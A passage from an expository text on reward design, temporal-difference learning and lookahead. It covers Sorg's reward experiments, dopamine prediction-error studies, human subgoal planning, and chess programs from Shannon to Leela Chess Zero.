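The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With a mid-range lifetime, it can learn but doesn't live long enough to benefit, so the best reward reverses the designer's preference and penalizes fishing. With a longer lifetime, the agent gains from fishing, and the best reward penalizes eating worms so that the agent doesn't eat its bait. For comparison, Sorg tested the designer's reward with the best constant added to it, which keeps the designer's preferences but changes early exploration. Agents with that reward took up fishing only when their lifetimes reached about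 40,000 steps.

In the middle range the agent pursues a proxy goal, and this helps the designer only if the agent's lifetime is short. Sorg compared the reward tuned for 25,000 steps with the one tuned for 26,000. The first agent quickly settled into eating worms. The second earned little at first, then learned to fish and had overtaken the first by step 26,000. A small change in the agent's circumstances can therefore require the opposite reward.

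### Designed rewards and leaf values in UCT

A designed reward might still work better than the best leaf values in a planner that samples paths instead of checking them all. Sorg and colleagues tested this with UCT, a planner that simulates a fixed number of paths from the current state. UCT records the average return after each action and, on later paths, favours actions that have a high average or that it has rarely tried. The early paths contain many poor moves, whose low returns stay in the averages and distort the scores at the root.

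The test world was a 5 × 5 maze with eight pits. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. The researchers made all moves reliable to isolate the errors from poor early paths. UCT simulated 100 paths per decision, with lookaheads from 1 to 15, and each of the 50 trials used a randomly drawn maze.

Both learned and optimal leaf values helped less as the lookahead grew. The learned values did better with a lookahead of 5 than with 15, and at 5 they beat the optimal values, so the best leaf values for a flawed search need not be the true ones. Learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour at every lookahead tested.

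The same pattern appeared in a maze with unreliable moves, where the planner drew only two samples for each action. With optimal leaf values, a lookahead of 1 beat a lookahead of 3. Each extra level of the tree added sampling errors that the leaf values could not correct.

However, the reward had a separate adjustable number for every combination of state, action and next state, while the leaf values had one number per state. The researchers also scored the agents in the same maze where the agents had learned the reward and the leaf values. In a 25-cell maze, a table of that size can encode the whole route, which would be impossible in a large environment.

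### Learning the reward while acting

The experiments with the bird ignore the cost of the search. Someone had to run the agent for 10,000 steps with each candidate, separately for every lookahead, and that computing time might have been better spent on planning deeper. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replace the search with a method called PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), which adjusts the reward while the agent acts. At each step, the agent does the following:

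1. It plans with the current reward weights and gives each action a score Q(a). It also computes how each score would change if each weight changed. For a weighted sum of features, this is the expected discounted total of each feature along the best plan.
2. It chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(τQ(a)), where a large τ makes the highest-scoring action almost certain.
3. It receives the designer's reward and shifts the weights to make its recent actions more likely, in proportion to that reward.

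Step 1 uses the same tree as the planning, so the computation per decision stays proportional to the planner's. If the model is fixed and some technical conditions hold, the weights converge, typically to a local optimum.

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in the three-corridor grid, now with moves that fail 10% of the time. They number the depths differently here, with depth 0 including the immediate reward. Depth 6 therefore covers six moves and the act of eating, which is always enough. The agents started with the designer's reward and ran for 5,000 steps, with results averaged over 130 trials. At every depth below 6, agents that adjusted their reward did better than those that kept it fixed.

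The form of the reward mattered too. When each combination of observation and action had its own weight, agents at all depths approached the best possible score. A reward with only four weights, based on how recently the agent had visited a place or acted there, worked faster at depths 3 to 5 but fell short of the best score at lower depths.

In another test, the agents had a false map that left out the inner walls. They still approached the best score eventually, but learning took more than ten times as long. Extra lookahead with this map slowed learning, and the agent that didn't use the map at all learned fastest.

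PGRD doesn't remove the search entirely. The researchers still chose the learning rate and another setting separately for each depth by trying many values.

### The same computing time, spent on deeper planning

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) compared using computing time to plan with using some of it to learn a reward. Weak mitigation means that a reward exists that improves on the designer's own, however long it takes to find. Strong mitigation requires an agent that spends part of its time learning a reward to outperform one that spends all of its time planning with the designer's reward. The paper measured time as processor time per decision.

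The smallest test uses a 5 × 3 grid with three corridors. A food item worth 1 lies at the end of one corridor and moves when the agent eats it. Every corridor also ends in a permanent food source worth 0.01 a bite, where a planner can get stuck if its search doesn't reach the larger reward. The planners searched every path to depths from 3 to 11. Learning the reward worked better than planning deeper when decision times were short, and the order reversed when they were longer. At depth 11 the ordinary planner was optimal. Other tasks had similar crossover points when the agents received a model in advance.

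| Task | Learning the reward wins below |
|---|---|
| Small foraging grid, full search | about 0.22 milliseconds per decision |
| Larger foraging grid with pits, UCT | about 8 milliseconds |
| Larger grid with dark rooms and a wrong model, UCT | about 2 milliseconds |
| Taxi, planning from simulated paths | about 4 milliseconds |

The taxi task comes closest to a test of subgoals. The agent must collect a passenger at one of four places and deliver them to another. One part of the agent chose among 36 rewards, and the other part planned with the chosen reward. The rewards included one for each of the 25 taxi positions and each of the five passenger positions. When the choice could depend on the current state, the agent learned to set a series of subgoals that a planner using little computation could reach. It did poorly when it had to find one reward to use in every state. The state-dependent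 version also failed when the planner had to learn its own model, perhaps because the planner's behaviour kept changing while the other part was learning how to direct it.

Bratman and colleagues also tested the method on Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions on the standard board. The agents played 30,000 games in each trial against a fixed UCT opponent. The learned reward was a weighted count of the pieces on each square. In the most computationally demanding setting, learning it nearly doubled the time per decision, but agents that learned a reward still scored higher than those that didn't when both had equal time.

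So the approach also works beyond toy grids. But the agents could adapt to one opponent over thousands of games, while the ordinary UCT agents learned nothing from one game to the next. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from learning to evaluate positions, which an agent could also do with a learned leaf value.

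## Experiments on how states before a reward acquire value

A designer can supply a leaf value, or an agent can learn one from its own experience, most often by temporal-difference (TD) learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this method as a model of how animals learn that one event predicts another, and neuroscientists have since looked for its signals in the brains of mice, rats, monkeys and people.

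### The prediction error

Each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′ and receives a reward r, it computes the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the return the agent expected from s. The sum r + γV(s′) is a slightly better estimate of the same thing, because one step of it is now fact instead of guesswork. The agent then moves its old estimate towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

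The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the new estimate replaces the old one, which works when moves always have the same result. When results are random, a smaller α is better because it averages over many visits.

In the thirteen-cell corridor, let γ = 0.9 and α = 1, and let every value start at zero. The planner still looks four moves ahead, but it now uses V at the leaves. On its first run, it wanders until it reaches cell 8 and then walks to the reward. Every move before the last has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so V doesn't change. The last move, from cell 11 to cell 12, has an error of 1, so V(11) becomes 1. On the second run, the move from cell 10 to cell 11 earns no reward but has an error of 0.9 because V(11) is now 1, so V(10) becomes 0.9. On the third run, V(9) becomes 0.81, and so on.

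Each success therefore extends value one cell further back, so the planner can stop wandering one cell sooner. After eight successes, cell 4 has a value of 0.478 and is within the planner's lookahead from cell 0.

| Run | Cells that already have value | Planner goes straight from | Average steps to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | cell 8 | 76 |
| 2 | 11 | cell 7 | 61 |
| 4 | 9 to 11 | cell 5 | 37 |
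| 6 | 7 to 11 | cell 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 5 to 11 | cell 1 | 13 |
| 9 | 4 to 11 | cell 0 | 12 |

The first eight runs take 300 steps in total, compared with 96 for eight direct walks.

With a smaller learning rate, value moves back at the same pace, but the amount that reaches earlier cells is much smaller. At α = 0.1, cell 4 has a value of about 0.000000005 after eight successes. An exact planner would still follow a difference that small, but in a neural network ordinary estimation error would swamp it. Such errors also build up over long chains.

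### Carrying value back faster

Three changes to the method shorten the wait.

With multi-step returns, the agent waits n moves before updating a state, then uses all n rewards plus the discounted value of the state it has reached. Each success therefore extends value back n cells instead of one. With n = 4, the first success gives values to cells 8 to 11 and the second to cells 4 to 7. A planner at cell 0 can then find higher values ahead after two successes instead of eight.

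An eligibility trace is a number that records how recently the agent visited a state. In one common version, the agent sets the trace to 1 at each visit and multiplies it by γλ on every later step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The agent applies each prediction error to all states in proportion to their traces. If λ = 1, one direct walk gives every cell in the corridor its correct value. If λ = 0.5, the same walk gives cell 4 a value of only 0.004, though this is still enough for an exact planner.

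In backward replay, the agent stores the moves of a run and afterwards updates the cells' values in reverse order. It starts with the move from cell 11 to cell 12, so cell 11 already has value when the agent updates cell 10. One successful run is therefore again enough to give value to every cell the agent visited before the reward.

Learning so much from one run makes the values depend on chance events in that run. If the agent first wandered for 70 steps, the early cells get values that are too low, because the detours count as delay. The cells in the corridor still end up in the right order, but where outcomes are random, a single lucky run can mislead the agent about every state it passed through.

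None of these changes shortens the first search for the reward. Until the agent finds it, every reward and every value is zero, so every error is zero and a trace or a replay has no error to spread. Starting with nonzero values can help, but then the designer has supplied the guidance, as with a shaping potential.

### Tokens that animals work for

Psychologists noticed long before TD learning that things that come before a reward can become rewarding themselves. They call such a thing a conditioned reinforcer if an animal will work to get it. In experiments John Wolfe published in 1936, chimpanzees learned to exchange poker chips for food at a vending machine, and then worked to get the chips.

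This result fits TD learning, since holding a chip is one step closer to getting a grape. It also fits a chimpanzee that plans ahead and wants the chip only as a means to the grape. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have to look at how the animals use their tokens. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* reviews later work on primates, which had mixed results. Some individual chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could represent the combined value of several different tokens. In other experiments, monkeys didn't exchange their tokens for a reward, or failed to plan how to get the most out of them. Those failures suggest that an animal can learn something about a token without planning well with it.

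In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for commercial shows, described teaching raccoons and pigs to pick up coins and deposit them in a container for food. The animals learned the routine and then got worse at it. The raccoons held on to the coins and rubbed them together, much as raccoons handle food. The pigs dropped theirs on the way, pushed them along the ground with their snouts and tossed them in the air. These behaviors delayed the food, and further training did not stop them.

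The coins began as a subgoal, and the animals came to treat them as if they were the food. But TD learning alone doesn't explain this well. A deposited coin is closer to the food than a coin in the paw, so it should have a higher value, and an agent that follows its values should let go of it. The Brelands explained the behaviour as instinctive food-gathering taking over. They reported problems from their business, without control groups, so their account can't establish how common the problem is or which part of the training caused it. Experiments on trained software agents that keep collecting a useless item can control such details.

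A related effect is easier to study in the laboratory. When a lever appears shortly before food drops into a tray, some rats go to the tray (goal-tracking), while others approach the lever and gnaw it (sign-tracking), even though this does nothing to bring the food. *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* (Kaveri and Nakahara, 2014) models both behaviors with an extended form of TD learning that divides the animal's reward prediction into a part tied to the cue itself and a part tied to the memory of reward that the cue evokes. A single value for each state, as in the corridor, cannot represent this difference.

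### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known biological evidence for TD learning comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) connected recordings from these neurons in primates with the theory of prediction errors. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* summarises the classic recordings, in which the neurons fire at a steady 4 to 5 spikes per second and depart from this rate in a characteristic pattern. The table compares this pattern with the TD error for a reward of 1, ignoring discounting.

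| Event | TD error | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected reward | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | rises |
| Cue that predicts the reward | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | rises |
| Reward that follows the cue | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | no increase |
| No reward after the cue | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | falls |

With training, the response moves from the reward to the cue. It stops there because the cue itself is unexpected. If another event reliably came before the cue, the theory predicts that the response would move to that event.

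Most of these experiments use a short sequence of one cue and one reward. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task in which monkeys went through several steps, with a chance of reward at each. The neurons' responses closely followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and what the monkeys had reason to expect. This is a stricter test than the pattern in the table because the responses have to match the size of the TD error at every step.

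*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) describes the experiment most like the corridor. Researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, as rats foraged in a maze where the rewards changed. Dopamine rose as a rat ran towards a reward, in proportion to the value of each place. Some changes in these values spread step by step along the path the rat had taken, as in TD learning. Others appeared throughout the maze, as if the rat had used an internal model to infer the value of places off that path. A planner with a model could likewise update the value of every cell in the corridor after its first success, without walking there again.

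### Looking for the backward shift

In one-step TD learning, the error has to move back from the reward to the cue through every moment in between, as it did through the cells of the corridor. For years, researchers who looked for this movement in dopamine recordings couldn't find it.

In *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) recorded dopamine signals in mice that were learning for the first time that an odour predicts water. They lengthened the delay between odour and water to compensate for the slowness of their measurements. During learning, the peak of the dopamine signal moved towards the odour by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. They examined each mouse separately because the speed of the shift varied, and found the shift in every mouse. Licking can disturb such recordings, but the mice's anticipatory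 licks peaked 877 milliseconds later than the dopamine on average and showed no consistent shift. The dopamine peak also shifted, but faster, when experienced mice learned that a formerly meaningless odour now predicted water. The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reports the shift in both the cells' activity and dopamine release.

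The earlier failures to find a shift were weaker evidence against TD learning than they seemed, because not every version of TD learning predicts a visible shift. In simulations by Amo and colleagues, a method that waits until the end of the trial and then updates every moment at once produced no shift. A version with eligibility traces produced a small bump that moved backwards, and a slow sensor made the bump easier to see. The shift therefore supports the idea that mice pass value back step by step, at least in part, but its absence would not have ruled out several faster variants.

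### The causal account

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue that dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining, rather than signaling a TD error. In their theory, an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for what came before it. If a cue has preceded the reward more often than chance would explain, the animal treats the cue as a cause, and the cue itself becomes an event worth explaining.

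The two theories often make the same predictions, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in mice where they differ. Several of these bear on how value spreads:

- Mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The TD error should start high and fall a little as the mice learn to expect sugar in this place. The dopamine response rose instead, in every mouse.
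- One cue predicted a second cue, which predicted the reward. In one-step TD learning, the second cue should gain its response first and pass value back to the first. The responses to both cues grew together and separated only later.
- In the same task, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. According to the TD model, the mice should then have learned nothing. All of them learned the task, and all developed a dopamine response to the first cue.
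- After mice had learned that a cue predicts sugar water, the researchers stopped giving it. The mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the cue still triggered dopamine long afterwards.

Jeong and colleagues also found no bump in dopamine moving backwards through the delay. Adding eligibility traces to TD learning does not explain the result of the test with two cues. The traces would raise the values of both cues at once, but the second cue would then already be expected when it arrived, so the response to it should have stayed small.

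The last result on the list matters for subgoals. In the corridor, TD learning eventually removes the value of cell 8 if the reward disappears. But if dopamine reflects value, some of the cue's value survived in these mice even though their behaviour had changed. According to the causal account, the animal remembers what used to cause the reward and separately learns that rewards have become rare.

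The strongest objection to these tests is that a TD model also needs a list of states, and nobody knows which states a mouse distinguishes. Jeong and colleagues used conventional assumptions about the states and concede that they can't rule out all others. They add that a theory can't be refuted if its states can be chosen freely.

### Replies and further evidence

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice to expect water after an odour that was followed by water 75% of the time. Some of the mice then began to receive extra water without warning, while others received the same extra water after a different odour. Only the mice that received it without warning licked less in response to the original odour. Their dopamine response to that odour also fell, and by more than in the mice whose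 extra water followed a different odour.

A TD model can explain this if the time between trials counts as a state with a value. The error at the original odour is then the value of that odour minus the value of waiting. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the error shrinks. Announced water mostly raises the value of the other odour. Under the causal account as Jeong and colleagues formulated it, the extra water should have weakened the original odour's link to reward in both groups.

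A TD model's predictions still depend heavily on the choice of states. One model that Qian and colleagues tried divides the whole wait into precisely timed steps and wrongly predicts a similar fall in both groups. To address the objection that the states are chosen arbitrarily, they also trained neural networks with TD learning without prescribing any states. The networks developed internal states similar to those of the best hand-built model.

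In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* proposes that mice may generalise from one odour to another. If some odour still comes before every drop of water, the mice continue to learn that odours in general cause water, and this protects the original association. Water that comes without an odour weakens the general belief too. This would explain the same data without TD errors, so the experiment alone can't decide between the two explanations.

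In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in five mice after an odour, in place of a natural reward. The odour gradually began to trigger dopamine by itself, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation was omitted. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. The researchers then used light to stimulate a group of neurons in the nucleus accumbens whose activity resembles value. Dopamine rose when the stimulation started and fell when it stopped, as it would if it tracked the difference between successive values.

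From these responses they estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second. They also cite an earlier estimate of 0.56 and another of about 0.9. A reward ten seconds away would count for about 0.2% of its size at 0.53, and about 35% at 0.9. If the discount factor for learning in general is near 0.53, this circuit could hardly learn about a reward a minute away without something valuable in between.

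I think the circuit evidence makes it hard to deny that part of the brain can compute a temporal difference.

The evidence that cues acquire value from later rewards is much stronger than the evidence for how they do so, and it is unclear whether ordinary learning depends on temporal-difference (TD) learning alone. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the dopamine response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks of training to grow. In a simple TD model, one value drives both changes, so they should happen together. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) finds that behaviour depends on how much a cue reveals about the timing of the reward, and that pairing alone doesn't predict behaviour.

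### How far people plan

A mouse that waits for water has nothing to plan. Experiments with people can show how far ahead they search and where they stop.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave people a task in which they chose sequences of moves with gains and losses. While evaluating a sequence, people stopped as soon as they came to a large loss. If a path begins with a loss of 100 and continues with a gain of 150, someone who stops at the loss scores it at −100 instead of 50. People kept stopping at large losses even when it was strongly against their interests, and a general dislike of losses didn't account for it. Human lookahead can therefore be long on one branch and end after a single move on another, rather than having a fixed length H.

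Lookahead also changes with practice. *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) fitted a search model to people's moves in a variant of four-in-a-row, and the best-fitting depth increased as players gained experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a model of this kind for practised players on a 4-by-9 board, and it searches about five moves deep. These depths are settings in a model that reproduces people's choices, so the estimates depend on how well the model captures a player's sense of which positions are good. A player with a better sense of this might need less search to make the same moves.

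Planning depth also depends on what counts as a step. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path through a grid on their phones and had to collect every gem without crossing the same point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some problems but led to a dead end in others, which required plans of up to eight gems. The researchers measured depth in gems, and each gem could be several moves away. Treating each gem as a subgoal lets a person plan across many more moves with the same number of mental steps.

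### Brain responses to a subgoal

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people's brains register progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards the goal. Participants steered a truck on a screen, first to a package and then to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. Many of the jumps put the package further from the truck but closer to the house, leaving the total distance the truck had to travel unchanged.

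In the theory being tested, a person pursuing a subgoal has a second value function that depends only on the distance to the subgoal. Suppose the package is 5 steps away and the house is 12 steps away by way of the package. The truck takes one step and the package jumps, so that the package is now 8 steps away and the house 11. With γ = 0.9, the prediction error for the whole delivery is 0.9 × 0.9¹¹ − 0.9¹² = 0, because the truck is one step closer to the house, as expected. The error for the subgoal is 0.9 × 0.9⁸ − 0.9⁵ = −0.20, because the package is farther away than expected. An ordinary TD learner that gets its reward only at the house should not react to the jump.

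In nine participants, scalp electrodes recorded a negative signal after such jumps, compared with jumps that left both distances unchanged. The signal was similar to the known response to disappointing outcomes. In brain scans of 30 others, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the frontal lobes, increased with the size of the predicted subgoal error. In a further 14 people, jumps that brought the package closer raised activity in the right nucleus accumbens but not the left.

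Another possible explanation is that people found picking up the package rewarding, in which case an ordinary TD learner would react too. To check this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues let 22 people choose between two packages before setting off. If picking up a package is rewarding in itself, people should prefer the nearer one. The participants' choices depended strongly on the total distance to the house, but the distance to the package had no detectable influence. They treated the package as a subgoal in the strict sense, since they tracked their progress towards it but wouldn't lengthen the trip to get it sooner.

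The choice test used different people from the scans, and it asked for a decision before the trip, when the whole route was visible. Someone already on the way to a package might weigh it differently. The effects in the nucleus accumbens were weak, and the groups were small by current standards. The participants knew the task well, so the study measured responses to existing subgoals, not how people acquired them.

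### Which subgoals people choose

Correa and colleagues (2023), in *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost*, proposed that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the route much worse.

The corridor shows how taking the computation used for planning into account can favour particular subgoals. Planning all twelve moves at once means checking 4,096 sequences. With one subgoal in cell 6, the planner checks 64 sequences for each half, or 128 in total. With subgoals in cells 4 and 8, it checks 48. With subgoals in cells 2 and 3, it checks 518, because nine moves remain after the second subgoal. All of these plans lead to the same twelve-step walk, so they differ only in how much computation the planning takes.

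Correa and colleagues tested the idea with 806 people on 30 small networks of connected places. Their theory matched people's choices of subgoals better than theories that ignored how much computation planning takes. A simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places matched even better. Such places also tend to be good subgoals under the theory, so people may be using the rule as a shortcut instead of calculating how much computation planning would take.

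People could choose subgoals in these networks by looking at the layout, without learning by trial and error which places were worth reaching. In the animal experiments, cues acquired value through experience, but the animals rarely had to use that value to plan. None of these studies taught people the values of distant places, restricted how far they could look ahead, and then checked whether their choices followed the values at the edge of that range. Such an experiment would directly test whether people use learned values as a planner uses its leaf values. It would also have to continue after the final reward was removed, because the mice stopped licking while their dopamine still responded to the cue, which shows that a cue can seem to have lost its value when judged by behaviour but not when judged by brain signals.

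## Game-playing programs with search and learned evaluation

In chess, the only reward is the result of the game, which usually comes dozens of moves after the program's first choice. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates how long a search to the end of the game would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one continuation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

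### Counting pieces at the edge of the search

Shannon proposed looking a fixed number of moves ahead and scoring the positions at that depth with an evaluation function. His example adds up each side's pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It then subtracts 0.5 for each weak pawn, adds 0.1 for each legal move, and takes the difference between the two sides' totals. In most searches, the program chooses its move using only these scores, which are called leaf values.

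The program also has to allow for an opponent who wants the lowest score. In one of Shannon's diagrams, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies to the three moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first move. This procedure, called minimax, works back through a deeper tree by taking the highest score at White's turns and the lowest at Black's.

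Material (the total value of a side's pieces) is a proxy for winning. The side with more material usually wins, but Shannon warns that such principles hold only statistically and that particular positions contradict them. Material also suits a short search because an advantage in it tends to last. Shannon wanted the evaluation to measure advantages that would persist beyond the calculated moves, and relied on the search to handle short-lived threats.

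Claude Shannon's chess evaluation function gave the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms together, so that checkmate would outweigh everything else. The program will therefore sacrifice its queen for a forced checkmate within its lookahead, but will keep the queen if the checkmate is one move beyond it. Whether material serves as a means or an end depends on whether checkmate is within the lookahead.

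### The horizon effect

A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge the last position if it is unsettled. If the search ends just after White's queen takes Black's queen, White appears to be nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon recommended continuing until the position is quiet. Later programs did this with a quiescence search, which typically follows only captures after the main search ends.

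Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described an error he named the horizon effect. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through an example with a search three half-moves deep, where a half-move is one player's turn. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4, and the bishop is lost whatever White does. If it retreats to b3, Black traps it by advancing another pawn from c5 to c4.

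The program first searches the retreat. The bishop moves to b3, Black's pawn advances to c4, and White makes any third half-move. The capture search then finds that Black captures the bishop. White loses 3 points, or 2 if the bishop takes a pawn first.

It then finds a line that looks better. White pushes a pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level, so Black takes the pawn instead. White then moves the bishop to b3, which uses up the three half-moves. The capture search leaves out Black's pawn move to c4 because that move captures nothing, so White appears to have lost one pawn and saved the bishop.

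| Line searched | Loss the program counts | What still happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b3, pawn to c4, any move | 2 or 3 points | nothing further |
| Pawn to e5, Black takes it, bishop to b3 | 1 point | pawn to c4 traps the bishop |

So the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is in the same danger, and Berliner expects the program to give a rook for a bishop to gain another delay. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) replays the sequence in modern notation. After both sacrifices, White has lost 3 points, as much as the threatened bishop was worth, and Black can still trap it. Berliner had seen programs keep making such sacrifices for five or six moves and turn a winning position into a hopeless one. As with the corridor planner that never left cell 0, replanning makes things worse because every new plan starts with another delay.

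A short search can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can push a pawn at once and force Black to give up a knight for it. White wins material but must then checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Two quiet bishop moves would instead ensure that the pawn becomes a queen. The program takes the knight because its search of three half-moves is too short to find the larger gain. Berliner blamed evaluation functions that make the program take whatever advantage the search can find.

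### Searching further in unsettled positions

Programmers responded by extending the search selectively. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program searched two half-moves further whenever it found a new best line, to see whether the apparent advantage lasted. In the bishop example, this extension is enough to reveal the pawn move to c4. Berliner objected that the extension finds only threats that take one move to carry out, and that moving the horizon doesn't remove it.

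Programs also extend the search by one half-move after each check. As the programmer Robert Hyatt (2006) explained in a forum post, a player in check has to respond to it, even when they could otherwise capture a queen. Without the extension, a program about to lose its queen could keep giving check until the search reached its depth limit, and wrongly evaluate the queen as safe.

These remedies are partial. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes a 1992 article by Tony Marsland that describes a position where even a search of eight half-moves may not be enough. Black can block an attack on the queen with one pawn after another, and a program whose extra search covers only captures will score the position as if giving up four pawns had saved the queen.

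People learned to exploit the effect. Friedel describes a trick he played in 1983 on a commercial chess computer whose knight was stuck in a corner. Taking the knight would have let the computer win easily with its pawns, so he moved his king away instead. The computer then gave up two pawns to delay the capture, and the game was drawn. Faster machines have made many such examples obsolete. A modern engine in a web browser, limited to a thousandth of a second per move, easily wins another endgame that programs of that time often failed to win.

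### From hand-set to learned evaluation

Shannon saw that a program could adjust its evaluation weights based on the results of its games, but he didn't think the methods then available were practical. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, another early paper, proposed calculating the weights statistically from positions whose value was known.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, learned the weights of its evaluation function by playing. It scored the current position directly, then searched a few moves ahead and passed the best score back. It then adjusted the weights to bring the direct score closer to the searched one. Temporal-difference learning also uses a later estimate to correct an earlier one.

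Samuel's learning rule did not use the result of the game. An evaluation that gave every position the same score would have been perfectly consistent but useless. To discourage this, Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage. The program could learn which positions led to more pieces, but Samuel supplied the link between pieces and winning.

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, removed that dependence. Its neural network learned to estimate a game's outcome through TD updates as it played against itself, with a reward only at the end of each game. The first version compared the positions it could reach with its current roll, and later versions also considered the opponent's replies. After 1.5 million training games, version 2.1 finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games.

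AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined learned evaluation with a deeper search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, follows the same method, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the training:

1. The program plays against itself, using a relative of the UCT search. A policy network suggests which moves to explore, and a value network predicts the game's result from each position the search reaches.
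2. For every position played, the policy network learns to match how often the search visited each move.
3. The value network learns to match the final result of the game.

The value network learns from a multi-step return that extends to the end of the game, so the result affects the values of early positions directly rather than through a chain of estimates. The program has no preset piece values, so a capture raises the value of a position only to the extent that similar positions have led to better results. The values are still averages over the program's own games and can be wrong in rare positions.

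### How much search a good evaluation replaces

In a 2018 paper in *Science*, David Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against the chess program Stockfish, which then used a hand-designed evaluation. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, although it examined only about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. Its better evaluation of positions made up for the smaller search, though the two programs also ran on different hardware and used different methods to choose which positions to search.

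Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed search from play. They used Stockfish 16 to produce 15.3 billion scores for moves in human games, then trained neural networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict those scores. The best network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on the website Lichess. It plays without looking ahead, but Stockfish had already searched to produce the scores it learned from, so much of the computation for search had moved from play to training.

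The network also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all had a predicted winning chance near 100%, it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move in some of these positions. As in the corridor, leaf values that are accurate on average don't help the planner choose a move if they are nearly equal.

The strongest programs still search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had a rating of 3652 and Leela 3444 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists on 19 April 2026. Under the usual rating formula, Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela. These ratings aren't comparable with the Lichess figure, which comes from different opponents and faster games. They also don't isolate the effect of search, because both programs combine it with a neural network. *Out-of-distribution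 Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that Stockfish now has a learned evaluation too.

Networks that play without search have also kept improving. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network as grandmaster-level when it uses only its policy. The paper's own match was a small test in which the network won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

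*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still put its advantage at +7, even though +3 already means a winning chance above 99%. Its estimate stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. More search helps little in such positions because the two sides can shuffle their pieces for longer than any search can follow, so the program has to recognise the fortress from the position itself. One game can't establish how often this happens, and Stockfish remains the higher-rated program.

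### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that plays well without search may still calculate future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for such calculations in Leela's policy network, used without Leela's search. The network has 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The paper counts half-moves, so the "third move" is the player's second, after the opponent's reply.

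The researchers kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, selecting those that Leela solved but a much weaker network did not, and where the opponent's reply was easy to predict. They then ran three kinds of test.

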